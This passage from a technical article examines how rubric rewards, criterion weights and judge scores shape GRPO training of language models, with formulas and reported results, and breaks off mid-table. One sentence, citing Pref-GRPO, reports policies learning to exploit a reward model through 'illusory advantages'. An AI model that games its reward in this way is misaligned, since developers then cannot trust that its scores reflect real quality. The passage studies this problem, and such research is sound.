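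The same calculation applies to rubrics. With seven equally weighted pass/fail criteria, the smallest step is 1/7 and the amplification can reach a factor of seven. With 0–10 verdicts on the same criteria, the smallest step is 1/70 and the factor can reach 70. A response that gets a 7 instead of an 8 on one criterion can receive the same advantage as a response that fails every criterion while the others in its group are perfect. The proposition also shows that the squared advantages have the same sum in every non-uniform group, so a group with a trivial difference has as much weight in the update as a group with a large one.

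*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses per prompt, the advantages are +1 and −1 however large the gap between the rewards, so they preserve only the order of the responses.

How much harm this does depends on how much of the gap is noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) splits each reward into true quality and random error. If the true rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, noise accounts for about 6% of the variance. If the responses are similar and the true spread is only 0.02, the same errors account for 86%. After the division, both groups push the policy equally hard. The division doesn't affect the chance that an advantage has the right sign, which Zheng and colleagues calculated, but it does change the size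 of the push when the sign is wrong.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when a learned reward model gave dense, noisy scores. It made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, where reward models give similar images nearly identical scores. The paper calls the result an "illusory advantage" and identifies it as the reason policies learn to exploit the reward model.

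The recommendation study found less harm in practice. For a two-billion-parameter model with fractional rewards, recall was 22.5% when dividing by each group's own standard deviation and 22.0% when dividing by that of the whole batch. The fractional reward also did as well as a 0/1 reward over three repeated runs. However, a program computed those rewards by matching titles against what people had recommended. A judge that scores similar responses adds its own errors, so the result is only partly reassuring for rubrics.

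### Scores from token probabilities

A language model that prints "7" also assigned probabilities to the other scores it might have printed. A developer can use these to compute an average instead of taking the printed number. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, do this with a trained scoring model that assigns one of five labels, from 0 to 4, to each quality of a piece of reasoning:

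$$s = \sum_{c=0}^{4} p_c \,\frac{c}{4}$$

$p_c$ is the probability of label $c$. If the model gives 60% to label 3 and 40% to label 4, the score is 0.85. If it gives them 55% and 45%, the score is about 0.86. Label 3 is the most likely in both cases, so a reward based only on the most likely label would be 0.75 for both.

Probability scores practically eliminate exact ties and uniform groups, which is not always an improvement. If all eight responses in a group meet a criterion, pass/fail verdicts give them equal scores and the group has no effect. Probability scores for the same responses might range from 0.970 to 0.975, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these differences into full-sized advantages unless the developer rounds or clips the scores first.

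Small probability differences can also reflect judge preferences unrelated to the rubric. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the log-probability that a judge assigns to a response as the reward, standardizes it within groups of eight, and studies how the judge's traits pass to the policy through these scores.

### Ratings that hardly vary

A scale with many points helps only if the judge uses them. Han and colleagues trained a planner, a model that writes reasoning for a second, frozen model to act on. Half of the reward was the result of tests on the second model's program or answer. The other half was a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raised the second model's success rate compared with no reasoning.

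In one experiment, the researchers replaced the trained scoring model with an ordinary judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which rated the reasoning from 0 to 10 against the same rubric. Of 600 logged ratings, 573 were a perfect 10. The mean, rescaled to between 0 and 1, was 0.990.

Their constant-judge lemma explains what such ratings do to training. Let $q$ be the success rate with a given piece of reasoning, $q_0$ the success rate without any, and $c$ the quality score. If $c$ is the same for every response in a group, the expected reward is

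$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}c\,(q - q_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)\,q - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,q_0$$

The last term is the same for all responses to the prompt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The factor in front of $q$ is positive and also the same for all of them, so the reward ranks the responses in the same order as their success rates. The judge uses compute but adds no information about quality. The same holds for a plain sum, since a constant rubric score added to an answer check also cancels.

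The test results are consistent with this. Across four coding benchmarks, the planner solved 51.5% of the problems with the ordinary judge, 52.3% with test results alone, and 54.9% with the trained scoring model. The researchers trained that model on groups of one sound solution and several deliberately flawed copies, for both math and code. On held-out math problems, it scored the sound solution above a flawed copy in 99% of pairs. Because the flaws were planted, a policy's own responses to one prompt may be harder to tell apart.

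Near-constant ratings are a bigger problem when they are the whole reward. If 4.5% of ratings are below the maximum, as in that log, and they fall at random, all eight ratings are the same in about 69% of groups of eight. In another 26%, exactly one response has a lower rating. That response gets −2.65 whether its rating is 9 or 2, so a large part of the training signal comes from isolated ratings that the judge might not repeat.

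### Limiting the amplification

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, leaving out the division by the standard deviation makes every advantage at most half as large. *Plan-R1*, a 2025 paper on planning vehicle trajectories, notes that the standard deviation of such rewards cannot exceed 0.5.

Developers choose other training settings, including the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, to suit a reward signal that has been enlarged by dividing by the standard deviation. Without the division, the penalty outweighs the reward and the policy barely improves. *Plan-R1* therefore divides by a fixed constant instead. This also corrects a bias in the original method, which weakened the updates that mattered most for safety because groups with unsafe trajectories had the most varied rewards.

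Using the standard deviation of the whole batch has a similar effect, because a group with tiny reward differences then gets tiny advantages. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also recommends filtering out prompts whose rewards hardly vary and using reward models that discriminate better.

Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, address uniform groups and exaggerated gaps together. Their reward is the share of explicit constraints that a response meets, such as a required ending or a forbidden word, and programs check each constraint. They sample the responses in a group at different temperatures, from cautious to highly random, so that the responses differ more. They also mix the usual advantage with a second one that compares the reward with a fixed standard:

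$$\delta_i = 2\sqrt{C}\,(r_i - 0.5)$$

$C$ is the number of constraints. With four constraints, a response that meets all of them gets +2 and one that meets none gets −2, even if the rest of the group did the same. A bounded function then caps both advantages, so a tiny standard deviation can no longer produce an extreme update.

Compared with standard GRPO, the full method raised by up to 5.0% the share of prompts on which a three-billion-parameter model met every constraint. However, under the fixed standard, if all eight responses meet three of four constraints, each gets +1 from the second advantage, so the update reinforces their shared mistake along with everything else.

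## The number of criteria and their fixed weights

A developer can also separate the responses in a group without changing the scale of each verdict, by adding criteria or weighting them unequally. However, a longer rubric has its own drawbacks, and the weights assigned to the criteria are poor predictors of how much each one influences training.

### What a longer rubric changes

*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) reports that 99.6% of rubrics in OpenRubrics, a public dataset, have between 5 and 15 criteria, with an average of 8.7. Each added criterion can catch something the others miss, but it also reduces their share of the reward. With equal weights, going from 7 criteria to 20 lowers the share of every criterion, including the decisive ones, from 0.14 to 0.05.

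*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a method that lengthens rubrics. A model drafts a rubric after seeing eight sample responses. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model adds two finer criteria. Filters then remove criteria that overlap with others or that favor a weak model's answers over a strong model's. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult response pairs, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 in three rounds.

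One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. A user wants the shortest possible sales email for a website speed service. The first rubric has seven criteria, including a 100-word limit. The final rubric has 30 criteria. One still covers concise language, but others ask for an analogy, a metaphor or story, case studies, statistics and an outline of the process. No short email could meet them all. With equal weights, brevity would fall from a seventh of the reward to a thirtieth.

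More criteria also require more judge calls. With 16 responses per prompt, 20 criteria take 320 calls, compared with 120 for an average of 7.5 criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes each call faster by using a judge with 1.7 billion parameters that generates no text. A small classifier uses the judge's internal state to estimate whether the response meets the criterion. A policy trained on these estimates improved from 0.232 to 0.643 on science rubrics. With an eight-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the policy reached 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long.

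*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a study of rubrics for multimodal generation, varied the number of criteria. The judge picked the preferred output in 69.8% of pairs with one criterion, 70.2% with five and 74.4% with twenty. The paper still suggests five as a default when the budget for writing rubrics is limited, because longer rubrics are more likely to contain noisy or redundant criteria. The percentages measure the judge's accuracy, so they do not show how much a policy trained with the rubrics would improve.

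### Short and long rubrics in one training run

A training batch usually mixes prompts with short and long rubrics. Suppose every criterion is worth one point and a response meets each one independently with probability 1/2. The total then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{K}/2$ for $K$ criteria, which is 1.3 points for 7 criteria and 2.2 for 20. Using these totals as rewards would give prompts with long rubrics larger reward gaps between responses just because they have more criteria.

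Dividing by the total weight reverses the imbalance. The reward's standard deviation becomes $1/(2\sqrt{K})$, or 0.19 for 7 criteria and 0.11 for 20. For a single answer check it is 0.5, more than four times the value for 20 criteria. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this difference, so each of the 20 criteria gets a smaller share of an equally strong update. In variants without that division, such as Dr. GRPO, which Shen and colleagues used, short rubrics still produce larger reward differences.

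Rao and Callison-Burch reduced the problem by training on about 320 prompts with four to nine criteria each, drawn from the most uniform category of the benchmark they used.

### Assigned and effective weights

School ratings have a similar problem. NCIEA's *Understanding Nominal and Effective Weights in School Accountability Systems* (2019) warns US states that the weights they assign to indicators often differ from the influence those indicators have on the final rating.

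For a pass/fail criterion, the difference is easy to calculate. Let $p_j$ be the share of responses in the group that meet criterion $j$. The verdict is 1 for this share and 0 for the rest, so its variance is $p_j(1-p_j)$. Multiplying the verdict by $w_j$ multiplies its standard deviation by $w_j$, which gives the effective weight:

$$e_j = w_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$$

A criterion's effective weight is its fixed weight times the standard deviation of its pass/fail verdicts, which is 0.5 when half the responses meet the criterion, 0.3 when 90% do and about 0.1 when 99% do. A criterion of weight 5 that 99% of responses meet therefore has about the same effective weight as a criterion of weight 1 that half of them meet. If every response meets a criterion, its effective weight is zero. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how much a criterion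 should count, which fixed points express, from how strongly its verdict separates the current responses.

The same pattern appears in the update. *CompoWorld* (2026) derives it for a rubric reward under GRPO and obtains a sum with one term per criterion, multiplied by its weight. All the terms share the group's standard deviation. For a pass/fail criterion, its contribution works out as

$$\frac{w_j}{\sigma}\,p_j(1-p_j)\,\big(g_j^{+}-g_j^{-}\big)$$

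where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted total, $g_j^{+}$ is the average direction that makes the responses meeting the criterion more likely, and $g_j^{-}$ is the same for the responses missing it. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ falls faster than the effective weight. At a pass rate of 99% it is only a twenty-fifth of its maximum, while the effective weight is a fifth. If the reward consists of a single pass/fail criterion, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and the factor that remains is also $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists for GRPO.

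The rubric-writing guide in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the model should fail about half of the criteria. A criterion has the most influence when its pass rate is 50%, which gives a reason for the rule. However, the rule applies to the rubric as a whole, so a policy can satisfy it by always meeting the same half of the criteria and always missing the other half, in which case every effective weight is zero.

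The table below gives the pass rates and effective weights for the four-response example. Its last column is the covariance between a criterion's points and the total reward, divided by the variance of the total reward.

| Criterion | Assigned weight | Met by | Pass rate | Effective weight | Share of reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | A, C, D | 75% | 1.73 | 35% |
| 2 | 3 | B, C | 50% | 1.50 | 35% |
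| 3 | 2 | C | 25% | 0.87 | 41% |
| 4 | 1 | B, D | 50% | 0.50 | −12% |

Criterion 1 has an assigned weight a third larger than criterion 2, but its effective weight is only 15% larger because most responses meet criterion 1. The last column also reflects which criteria are met together. Criterion 3 has the largest share because only C meets it, and C also meets criteria 1 and 2. Criterion 4 has a negative share because B and D both gained a point from it but scored below the group mean, so the update makes both less likely. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, showed for educational tests that a component's unique contribution to the variance of a total is unambiguous only if the components are uncorrelated. The effective weight is therefore exact for uncorrelated criteria and approximate for the rest.

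With equal weights, the rewards are 0.25 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.75 for C and 0.5 for D, so B overtakes A and ties with D. The advantages are −1.41, 0, +1.41 and 0, so the update from this group no longer pushes the probability of B or D up or down. Criterion 1 no longer has any influence, because the three responses that meet it average 0.5, the same as B, which misses it. If criterion 1 required a safe dose, training on this group would no longer teach the policy to give one.

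Effective weights also change during training, even when the assigned weights stay fixed. Suppose 98% of responses to the bicarbonate question come to use the correct formula, while half explain why the first correction is only partial. The formula criterion then has an effective weight of 0.7, despite its assigned weight of 5, while the explanation criterion has an effective weight of 2 and an assigned weight of 4.

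### Criteria that overlap

If three criteria of weight 1 describe the same property, responses tend to meet all three or none, so the three act like one criterion of weight 3. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a question about longer hours. A response that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks scores lower than a less informative one whose recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an experiment with reweighted rubrics in which 11.3% of the criteria were tagged as duplicates, almost as many as the 13.5% tagged as critical.

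Shen and colleagues calculate what overlap costs a judge that compares two responses. In their simplest case, each of $m$ criteria favors the better response with the same average strength $\mu$, its errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two criteria have correlation $\rho$. The probability of choosing the wrong response is then at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

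The second fraction is how many independent criteria the $m$ criteria are equivalent to. With no correlation, 20 criteria are equivalent to 20 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 7 criteria are equivalent to 3.2 independent ones and 20 criteria to 4.2, and no number of criteria is equivalent to more than 5. Going from 7 to 20 criteria therefore adds about as much as one independent criterion.

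Their remedy sets the weights from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the verdicts, which they can estimate from sample responses without human labels:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. For unrelated criteria, the formula gives each a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which makes all effective weights equal. For two criteria with equal spread and a correlation of 0.8, it gives each about three quarters of the weight of an unrelated criterion. The pair then influences the reward as much as two unrelated criteria would, so near-duplicates are still overcounted, and the method relies on its filter to delete them. The formula also gives a criterion that 99% of responses meet five times the weight of one that half of them meet, so failing the first, even because of a judge's mistake, lowers the reward much more than failing the second.

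With GPT-4o as the judge, equal weights gave 70.0% accuracy on JudgeBench, model-written weights 72.4% and correlation-aware weights 73.3%. When the researchers raised the stopping limit for refinement from 15 rejected proposals to 20, accuracy with equal weights fell to 66.3%, while accuracy with correlation-aware weights barely changed, at 73.1%. The researchers attribute the drop to noise from correlated criteria.

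### Training with different weights and fewer criteria

Gunjal and colleagues tested what happens to the policy when part of the rubric is missing. They reused their HealthBench setup, in which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers.

| Rubric used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| All criteria | 37.2% |
| All except pitfalls | 37.2% |
| All, without importance labels | 38.8% |

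Dropping everything except the essential criteria lowered the score by 2.3 points, so the less important criteria helped. In the RaR-Medicine dataset, an average question has only about 2.4 essential criteria. If the rubrics here were similar, rewards based on those criteria alone could distinguish few levels of quality. Pitfall criteria made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because a model is bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. If the policy rarely makes the mistake, almost every response passes, so the criterion has little effective weight.

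Removing the labels raised the score by 1.6 points, but this is weak evidence against weighting. Another run in the paper, also with rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers, scored 35.9%, so differences of this size may come from details of the setup. It is also unclear whether the judge or a formula combined the criteria. Removing the labels would make the weights equal if a formula was used, but would leave the judge to choose its own weights if it gave an overall rating.

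*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares two sources of weights for rubrics that score agents that use tools. The rubrics group criteria into four dimensions: safe choice of tools, safe inputs to the tools, a safe final answer, and helpfulness. In one version a model wrote the dimension weights for each task, and in the other the researchers fixed them. Across three policies, fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and tool-use scores differed by at most one point in either direction. The experiment tested weights on whole dimensions, so it does not show whether weights on single criteria matter.

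Removing a dimension had much larger effects. For Qwen3-8B, removing the final-answer dimension lowered safety by 12.0 points, and removing the tool-choice dimension lowered it by 5.7. Removing the tool-input dimension raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered the tool-use score by 3.8.

*Think-with-Rubrics* found a similarly small effect of weights on instruction following. Counting mandatory rules twice as much as recommended principles gave an average of 45.2% on two benchmarks, compared with 44.6% for equal weights.

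Shen and colleagues trained two policies with the three kinds of weights and tested them on BiGGen Bench, which covers general assistant tasks, and on a hard subset of HealthBench. The "one-pass" column shows results for a policy trained with a rubric that a model wrote in a single step, without the splitting and filtering.

| Policy and test | Untrained | One-pass rubric | Refined, equal weights | Refined, model-written weights | Refined, correlation-aware weights |
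|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, BiGGen Bench | 77.9 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B, BiGGen Bench | 67.0 | 66.9 | 68.6 | 68.0 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 55.9 | 59.3 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 61.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, HealthBench-Hard | 37.1 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 48.5 | 49.3 |

Model-written weights were slightly worse than equal weights on one test and slightly better on the other. Correlation-aware weights beat equal weights by 1.5 to 2.5 points in all four rows. The refined rubrics with equal weights beat the one-pass rubrics by 0.4 to 2.1 points, but refining changes both the number and the quality of the criteria. Testing the effect of number alone would require dropping criteria at random from a good rubric and training a policy on the rest, which neither Gunjal and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues did.

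Yang and colleagues report the clearest training gains from weighting criteria by importance. They start with a rubric that mixes one essential criterion with minor ones. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might have one criterion each for a correct answer, a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, a response that only answers "Paris" scores 1/3, while a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores 2/3.

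To set better weights, a model compares every pair of criteria and decides which is more important for the prompt. It judges each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two answers agree. The preferred criterion should have $\alpha$ times the weight of the other. The method turns these ratios into one set of weights and repeats the comparisons if they contradict each other too much. With $\alpha = 3$, the weights in the example are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct response wins by 0.6 to 0.4. However, a fixed ratio only protects an essential criterion from a limited number of minor ones. With four minor criteria instead of two, the correct response would lose again, 3/7 to 4/7.

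In GRPO training of three policies with three to seven billion parameters on real user prompts, these weights beat equal weights on all 15 measures. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the length-corrected win rate rose from 19.1% to 23.5%, from 33.8% to 37.7% and from 43.7% to 46.4%. Weights that a model assigned directly, averaged over several attempts, beat equal weights on 13 of the 15 measures.

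These gains are larger than those in the other studies, and the quality of the weights may explain part of the difference. When Yang and colleagues asked a model for all the pairwise comparisons in one request, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 78.3% to 75.8%, just below the 76.2% achieved with equal weights. Weights that a model assigns to a whole rubric at once, as in the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, may therefore add little. Careful weighting also requires many comparisons, 56 per prompt for eight criteria and 380 for 20, though the model makes them only once for all the responses.

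### Why equal weights often do well

Equal weights have a long record outside machine learning. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that formulas combining several numerical measures predicted outcomes, such as a student's grades, better than human intuition did, whether their weights were statistically fitted or much cruder. Dawes called equal weighting "quite robust" for such predictions. In a related talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes reviewed cases in which even random weights beat human judges, provided that each weight had the right sign. Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary that a formula with equal weights is likely to predict new cases as accurately as one with fitted weights.

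A short calculation shows why this is plausible for rubrics. If seven unrelated criteria have equal pass rates and carry the bicarbonate weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, with the pitfall counted as a criterion to meet, the weighted and equally weighted totals have a correlation of 0.92. If every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.2, the totals have a correlation of 0.97. Many rankings of responses would be the same with either set of weights, which fits the small effects that most of the training experiments found.

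Dawes's rule applies only partly to rubrics. It requires measures on a comparable scale, which in a rubric would mean equal effective weights, as in the correlation-aware method of Shen and colleagues. Equal weights on raw verdicts do not produce equal effective weights when pass rates differ. The rule also requires measures that are relevant and point in the right direction, but a model-written rubric may include criteria that have little to do with a good answer, such as a friendly closing.

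Another difference from predicting a student's grades is that a policy changes in response to its rewards, so the pass rates that determine the effective weights change too. *Focal Reward* (2026) found that fixed weights brought only mild improvements on criteria that the policy still often failed, which is one reason some methods adjust the weights during training.

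## Weights and scores adjusted to the responses being compared

With fixed weights, a criterion's influence changes with its pass rate, even if the developer doesn't want it to. Several methods keep the rubric and judge unchanged and use the current responses to recalculate how much each verdict counts. One limits extreme scores from the judge, two shift weight toward criteria on which the responses differ, and one replaces the weighted sum with an estimate of each response's quality.

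### Unequal gaps between passing and failing scores

A judge can give a graded score even for a yes-or-no question. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtract the log-probability of "No" from the log-probability of "Yes". A positive score means the judge rates the criterion as met, and a larger positive score means higher confidence.

The reward gain of a criterion, $\Delta_k$, is the judge's average score for responses that truly meet it minus its average score for those that truly miss it. Suppose the judge typically gives +4 and −4 on one criterion and +15 and −15 on another. The gains are 8 and 30, so the second criterion has almost four times the influence of the first in an equally weighted average of the scores. Fan and colleagues call this reward gain imbalance. With Mistral-7B as the judge on PointRubric, a dataset with a true label for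 every criterion, the gains averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

For pass/fail verdicts, the gain is the share of truly passing responses that the judge passes minus the share of truly failing responses that it passes. This gain averaged 0.71 on the same data and also varied between criteria.

Take two responses $i$ and $j$ that truly meet $S_i$ and $S_j$ of $K$ criteria, with $S_i$ larger than $S_j$. Let $t_k$ be 1 if only $i$ meets criterion $k$, −1 if only $j$ does, and 0 otherwise. The difference between their rewards is exactly

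$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)\,t_k}_{\text{imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the distance between the score of response $i$ on criterion $k$ and the judge's typical score for a response that meets or misses it. The base signal always favors the response that meets more criteria, but the other two terms can go either way.

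For example, suppose the judge typically gives ±4, ±5 and ±15 on three criteria. Response X meets the first two and response Y meets only the third. Meeting a criterion raises its score by 16 points on average, so the base signal favors X by 5.33 points. The imbalance is −9.33, so X loses by 4 points although it meets more criteria. If X instead met the second and third criteria and Y met only the first, the imbalance would add 5.33 points to X's lead. On PointRubric, the raw scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better response and 86.4% when it favored the worse one.

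### Removing the imbalance and limiting it

Fan and colleagues found that the obvious remedy, rescaling each criterion so that failing responses average 0 and passing ones average 1, lowered the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.30% to 70.26%. They rescaled using the true labels, which a developer would not have during training. On RubricHub-6, a set with 16 criteria and six responses per prompt, the share fell from 14.87% to 12.39%.

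Dividing scores by the gain removes the imbalance but gives more relative weight to the residual on low-gain criteria. If the judge's scores scatter by 2 points around their typical values on every criterion, the scatter after division is 0.25 for a criterion with a gain of 8 and 0.07 for one with a gain of 30. The criteria on which the judge separates responses least clearly therefore become the noisiest part of the reward. Raw scores give these criteria less influence, so part of the imbalance discounts unreliable judgments.

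The paper's alternative, Dual-Center Clipping, keeps the differences between gains but limits how much a single score can contribute. It pools and sorts the scores of all responses on all criteria, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and takes the median of each. It then raises scores below the lower median to that median and lowers scores above the higher median to that one. The method needs no labels and recalculates both medians for every response group.

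In the example, the six scores are −15, −5, −4, 4, 5 and 15, and the two medians are −5 and 5. After clipping, X has scores of 4, 5 and −5, while Y has −4, −5 and 5. X's average is now 2.67 points higher than Y's. Pass/fail verdicts would also rank X first here, but they give the same score to many responses that differ, and this test counts a tie as an error. The table gives the percentage of groups ranked entirely correctly.

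| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Pass/fail | Probability of "Yes" | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3 | 31.4 | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9 | 2.3 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9 | 62.8 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0 | 17.2 | 36.1 | 42.1 |

Switching to the stronger judge helped more than clipping did. On PointRubric's separate test split, clipping beat raw scores by 4.4 points with Mistral-7B but did 0.6 points worse with Qwen3.6-27B. Fan and colleagues also tried the benchmark's official importance weights on this split, which lowered accuracy in four of ten settings. The correct order in this test depends only on the number of criteria met, so the test cannot show whether importance weights are useful.

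The difference was larger in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. A separate scoring model rated the policy's writing on WritingBench. The policy scored 43.3 before training, and training raised this to 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipped scores. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations below 0.5. Raw scores and probabilities had ranked responses about equally well, so ranking accuracy alone does not explain the results. GRPO also uses the distances between rewards, and a single extreme score can dominate a group's advantages even when the order is right. The experiment did not train a policy on pass/fail verdicts, the most common choice.

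### More weight where responses differ

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, start from the criteria that cancel out of the advantage because every response in a group gets the same verdict. They sampled responses from two untrained policies on 1,300 prompts and had a judge check every criterion. Depending on the policy and dataset, 17% to 26% of the criteria were passed by every response in a group, and 20% to 33% were failed by every response. Together, these criteria held 45% to 51% of the weight. The human-assigned weights were essentially uncorrelated with how much the verdicts varied.

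Their method, POW3R, keeps the human weights but multiplies each by a factor that depends on this variation. It first divides the criteria into categories, such as truthfulness and completeness, and gives each category an equal share of the reward. Within a category, it divides the standard deviation of each criterion's verdicts by the weighted average for the category. The target for the factor is

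$$\hat\alpha_j = \mathrm{clip}\big(0.5 + 0.5\,\rho_j,\; 0.67,\; 1.5\big)$$

where $\rho_j$ is that ratio. Suppose a category has three criteria of equal weight, which 100%, 50% and 87.5% of the responses meet. The targets are 0.67, 1.39 and 1.09. The factors start at 1 and move a fifth of the way to their targets after each epoch.

Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R widens the spread of rewards within a group by 25% to 37%. Most of this increase would disappear when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If a rubric has one category and its varying criteria all have the same pass rate, moving weight to them from uniform criteria multiplies every difference between rewards by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. POW3R changes the advantages when it shifts influence between criteria with different pass rates or restores influence to a category in which most criteria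 are uniform.

They trained six policies with four to eight billion parameters, three on questions about images and three on HealthBench. GPT-5.4-nano judged responses during training, and GPT-5.4-mini judged responses in the tests. Each score is the average of three runs.

| Policy and test | Weighted sum | Balanced categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, image questions | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
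| Qwen3-VL-8B, image questions | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, image questions | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, HealthBench | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R scored highest in every row, beating the weighted sum by 1.6 to 3.1 points. On average, about half of this gain came from balancing the categories, and the adaptive factors added the remaining 0.8 to 2.2 points.

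The claim that POW3R also learns faster is harder to accept. On Qwen3-VL-4B, it reached a validation score of 46 at step 83, while the weighted sum needed 249 steps and balanced categories needed 332. But if an epoch is one pass over the 8,000 training prompts, the factors would not change for at least 250 steps under the listed batch settings. Until then, POW3R would be identical to balanced categories. Either the researchers updated the factors more often than the description suggests, or something else caused the early lead.

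Judge errors can also look like useful variation. If every response meets a criterion but the judge wrongly fails 9% of them at random, the standard deviation of the verdicts is 0.29, more than half of the maximum of 0.5, so POW3R gives weight to noise. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judge errors affect the factors, though the methods ranked in the same order with two different judges.

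### Weighting by variance

In *Check Your Work*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) base each criterion's weight on the variance of its scores across the responses. Their method, DIVA (discriminative variance weighting), is meant to stop trivial or redundant criteria from diluting the reward. With Qwen3-8B, they report an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

A criterion with a high pass rate already has a low effective weight, and variance weighting lowers it further. With equal weights, a criterion that half the responses meet has 1.7 times the effective weight of one that 90% meet. Making the weights proportional to the variance raises this ratio to 4.6.

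Shen and colleagues' correlation-aware weighting does the reverse and raises the weight of criteria with little variance. As a baseline, *RuACT* (2026) uses a simplified POW3R that multiplies each weight by $1 + 2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the criterion's pass rate. The table shows each method's multiplier on a criterion's weight, relative to that multiplier at a pass rate of 50%.

| Method | 50% pass | 87.5% pass | 99% pass |
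|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance weights | 1 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Simplified POW3R | 1 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Correlation-aware weights, unrelated criteria | 1 | 1.51 | 5.03 |

Shen and colleagues and Cook and colleagues both report gains, although their formulas make opposite adjustments. Their experiments used different policies, rubrics and baselines, so the results do not show which adjustment is better.

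### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Every method so far still adds up scores. Rubric Response Theory (RRT), which Yazdani and colleagues adapted from the statistics of educational testing, treats the verdicts as evidence about one hidden number, the quality $z$ of the response. Each criterion has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. A response passes with probability

$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

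where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response whose quality equals the difficulty has an even chance of passing. The higher the discrimination, the more sharply this chance rises with quality.

RRT assumes that quality $z$ follows a normal distribution before any verdicts are known. It then finds the most probable value of $z$ given all the passes and failures, and uses it as the GRPO reward. This calculation does not use the rubric's points.

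Suppose a rubric has an easy, a medium and a hard criterion, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Each criterion has a discrimination of 1 and the same weight. Quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Response | Easy | Medium | Hard | Share met | Estimated quality | Advantage from share met | Advantage from RRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | | 0.67 | 0.34 | +1 | +1.14 |
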